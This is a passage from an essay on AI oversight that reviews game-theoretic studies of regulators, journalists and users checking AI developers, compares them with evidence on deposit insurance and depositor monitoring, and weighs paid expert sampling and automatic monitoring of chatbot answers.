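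Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only partly. When developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, so developers become unsafe again. In the simulations where unsafe AI did more harm than good, users never came to trust it.

The alternative is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its payoff of 4. If enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains from enforcing even when nobody is breaking the rules, as long as more than an eighth of users make their trust depend on its record. The arrangement worked at that cost but failed when enforcement cost 5, more than the regulator stood to lose. At the higher cost, it could even leave users worse off, because they went without AI that would have been somewhat useful despite being unsafe.

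This result depends on where the evaluator's money comes from. A benchmark operator that sells advertising or analysis might lose income if the public stopped believing its scores, but an institute that taxpayers fund or an auditor that developers pay might not. The model also assumes that users can see the regulator's record accurately and without effort, although a bad evaluator is often harder to recognise than a bad answer.

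Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). In single-round games, making trust conditional encouraged trust and compliance when GPT-4o played all the roles, but trust stayed low when Mistral Large did. This is weak evidence about people, but it shows that the result can change when players don't behave as the theory assumes.

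### Journalists as outside checkers

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators, such as journalists, who advise users on whether to adopt a product. A commentator can either guess or spend resources on an investigation, which always reveals the truth. In one version, commentators investigate developers. If they do this well, users avoid unsafe products, developers make safe ones, and regulators stop investing in checks.

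Commentators appear to crowd out the regulator here largely because of the assumed payoffs. Enforcement has a cost, and the regulator gains from it only when it catches an unsafe developer whose product somebody uses. Once commentators warn everybody away from unsafe products, there is no such developer to catch, so enforcement brings the regulator nothing.

In the main simulations of this version, regulators had no incentive to enforce even without good reporting, so good reporting could not have crowded out enforcement. Enforcement cost 0.5, and catching an unsafe developer earned 1. A commentator who guessed was wrong half the time, so even if every developer was unsafe, users adopted the product only half the time. A regulator who enforced would therefore earn 0.5 on average, just enough to cover the cost. If catching a developer earned 3, a regulator could gain 1 on average by enforcing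 when commentators guessed but would lose 0.5 by enforcing when they investigated, so good reporting would crowd out enforcement.

In the other version, commentators investigate regulators. Users then adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules, so good reporting strengthens official checks. The effect of reporting therefore depends on whether commentators investigate the products or the regulators.

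Commentators also need a reason to investigate. If all users follow their advice, investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the chance that a guess would be wrong, multiplied by the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. If a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, an investigation that costs 5 is worthwhile only if that sum is more than 10. A newspaper that can publish false reassurance without losing readers has little reason to test a chatbot properly.

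*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator and tests whether media reporting can be enough by itself. Users can trust every developer, trust none, follow a free source that is right half the time, or pay 0.1 for a source that is right 90% of the time. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Developers earn 0.4 per customer and pay 0.1 for safety.

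If everyone followed the good source and it was right with probability q, safety would be worthwhile when (2q − 1) × 0.4 exceeded the cost of safety. The source would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time at a safety cost of 0.1, and more than 75% at 0.2. The actual limits are tighter because not everyone pays for good information. In simulations with a good source that was 90% accurate, cooperation broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25 or the source cost more than about 0.35.

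Good reporting doesn't last because of users' incentives. At a price of 0.1, the good source is worth buying only if between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. Users do better by trusting every developer when the share is higher, and by avoiding AI altogether when it is lower. When most developers are safe, users stop using the good source, unsafe developers multiply, and users go back to the source.

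Some markets in the model don't recover. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe developers and no users. Markets escaped this state in simulations where people occasionally tried a new strategy at random. The percentages depend on the chosen payoffs, but the cycle has a more general cause, which is that buyers gain least from information about bad products when hardly any products are bad.

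### What depositors did after governments insured them

Bank deposits offer evidence on crowding out. A depositor who could lose money if a bank fails has reason to check whether the bank is sound, and to withdraw money or demand more interest if it isn't. Deposit insurance removes most of that reason.

Russia's deposit insurance scheme, introduced in 2004, provides an unusually good test because it covered households but not firms. *The effect of deposit insurance on market discipline* compared the two groups and found that households became markedly less sensitive than firms to how much capital a bank had. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, so households were less attentive to whether their bank was safe.

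Karas, Pyle and Schoors (2021), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Bank Risk*, then tested whether banks took more risk as discipline from depositors weakened. Banks that had relied more on household deposits lost more of this discipline, and their risk rose more over the following years, as measured by bad loans, reserves against bad loans and failures. The result held in a comparison of private Russian banks with state-owned and foreign-owned ones, whose depositors had already felt protected. The comparison is fairly convincing, although those two control groups had only about 40 banks each.

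Ioannidou and de Dreu's study of Bolivia, *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, found that depositors disciplined banks significantly less when insurance covered more than 60% of deposits, and not at all when it covered all of them.

The wider evidence on bank risk is mixed. Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024), in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, review many studies that found greater risk after governments introduced or extended deposit insurance, and some American and Canadian studies that did not. Insurance prevents panics but also weakens market discipline. In an earlier study with a co-author, they found that generous schemes made banks riskier in normal years but safer during the 2008 financial crisis, and that the overall effect was harmful.

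People may start monitoring again if they doubt their protection. In the crisis that led to Cyprus's bailout, the announcement that insured depositors there would lose money prompted depositors in Portugal to move savings between Portuguese banks. AI users might likewise start checking after a scandal over a benchmark or auditor. But they would have to know how, and users who have relied on ratings for years may have lost the habit.

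Deposit insurance pays depositors back, while an evaluator's report leaves the user with the loss. In the inspection game, a refund that cut the user's loss from 50 to 25 would double shirking to 4%, whereas a weak evaluator leaves shirking unchanged. The bank studies are therefore better evidence that people stop monitoring when they feel protected than that independent tests will make AI developers careless.

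Reassurance can reduce checking of AI answers too. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people opened sources much less often when they could see the model's confidence. That information came from the AI system, so people might react differently to an independent error rate. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same chatbot, showing only one of them an audited error rate, and recording how often each group opened the sources.

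### What evaluators learn from users

Users who check can also help evaluators do their job better. In May 2024, somebody asked Google why cheese wasn't sticking to their pizza, and its new AI summary suggested adding glue to the sauce. According to Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, a post about the answer spread on social media, newspapers picked it up, and Google adjusted the feature. A professional tester might have asked thousands of questions about cooking without asking that one.

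Evaluators can learn what to test from reports like this. After seeing one absurd recipe, a tester can write hundreds of new questions to check whether a system mistakes jokes for advice. Evaluators need a steady supply of new test ideas because old questions leak into training data or become too easy. Users also notice when a product changes between tests, as they did with the Claude server fault that Anthropic's own evaluations missed.

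An evaluator that depends on users' reports can look stronger than it is. Suppose it detects 6% of shirking by itself, plus one percentage point for every percentage point of answers that users check. When users check 10% of answers, it detects 16% of shirking, well above the 10% needed to deter it. If users then stop checking because the evaluator seems sufficient, its detection rate drops to 6%, which is too low to deter shirking. The game settles with users checking about 2% of answers and the evaluator detecting about 8% of shirking, so in this example users need to keep checking, but only a little.

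Users can also expose bad evaluators. If a chatbot with an excellent coding score keeps producing programs that fail, programmers will start to doubt the score. Similarly, Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt note that large depositors without full insurance demand higher interest from risky banks, which gives regulators a warning. But such warnings can come late. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's customers had deposits above the insurance limit, yet the run that destroyed the bank in 2023 took only two days. AI users would give even less warning of errors they can't recognise, such as invented legal citations.

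### Paid checkers and automatic monitoring

An evaluator could measure accuracy without millions of people checking their answers, by paying experts to examine a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission. At $5 an answer, checking 5,000 would cost $25,000. If the true error rate rose from 2% to 3% between two samples of that size, the evaluator would very probably notice. The sample would also reveal errors that users miss. If 1% of the answers contained an invented citation, experts would find about 50 of them, even if few users had complained.

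Complaints work better for rare faults that anyone can recognise. Suppose an error as ridiculous as the pizza glue occurs once in every 100,000 answers. A sample of 5,000 answers would have about a 5% chance of including it. But among 100 million answers, it would reach 1,000 people, and if each had a 1% chance of posting it online, somebody almost certainly would.

Automatic monitoring could close some of this gap, because an AI checker can read far more answers than a team of experts. It might work reasonably well, since in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI tool did better. But a checker trained on similar data may make the same errors as the system it checks, so experts would need to recheck some of its verdicts, including those on answers it marked correct.

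Experts and software can't always tell from a conversation whether the answer was good. They can look up a legal citation, but they may not know whether a restaurant was open, a repair stopped a leak or a program worked on the user's computer. An evaluator could pay a few thousand users to report what happened afterwards. These users could also share their conversations, so the evaluator wouldn't have to ask the developer for its records.

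Paid checking could therefore supply most of the information that users now provide for free, and some that they don't. It would need a permanent budget, and whoever paid for it would have some influence over what the checkers examined and published. Users are unreliable checkers, but no developer or funder can stop all of them from posting the bad answers they find.
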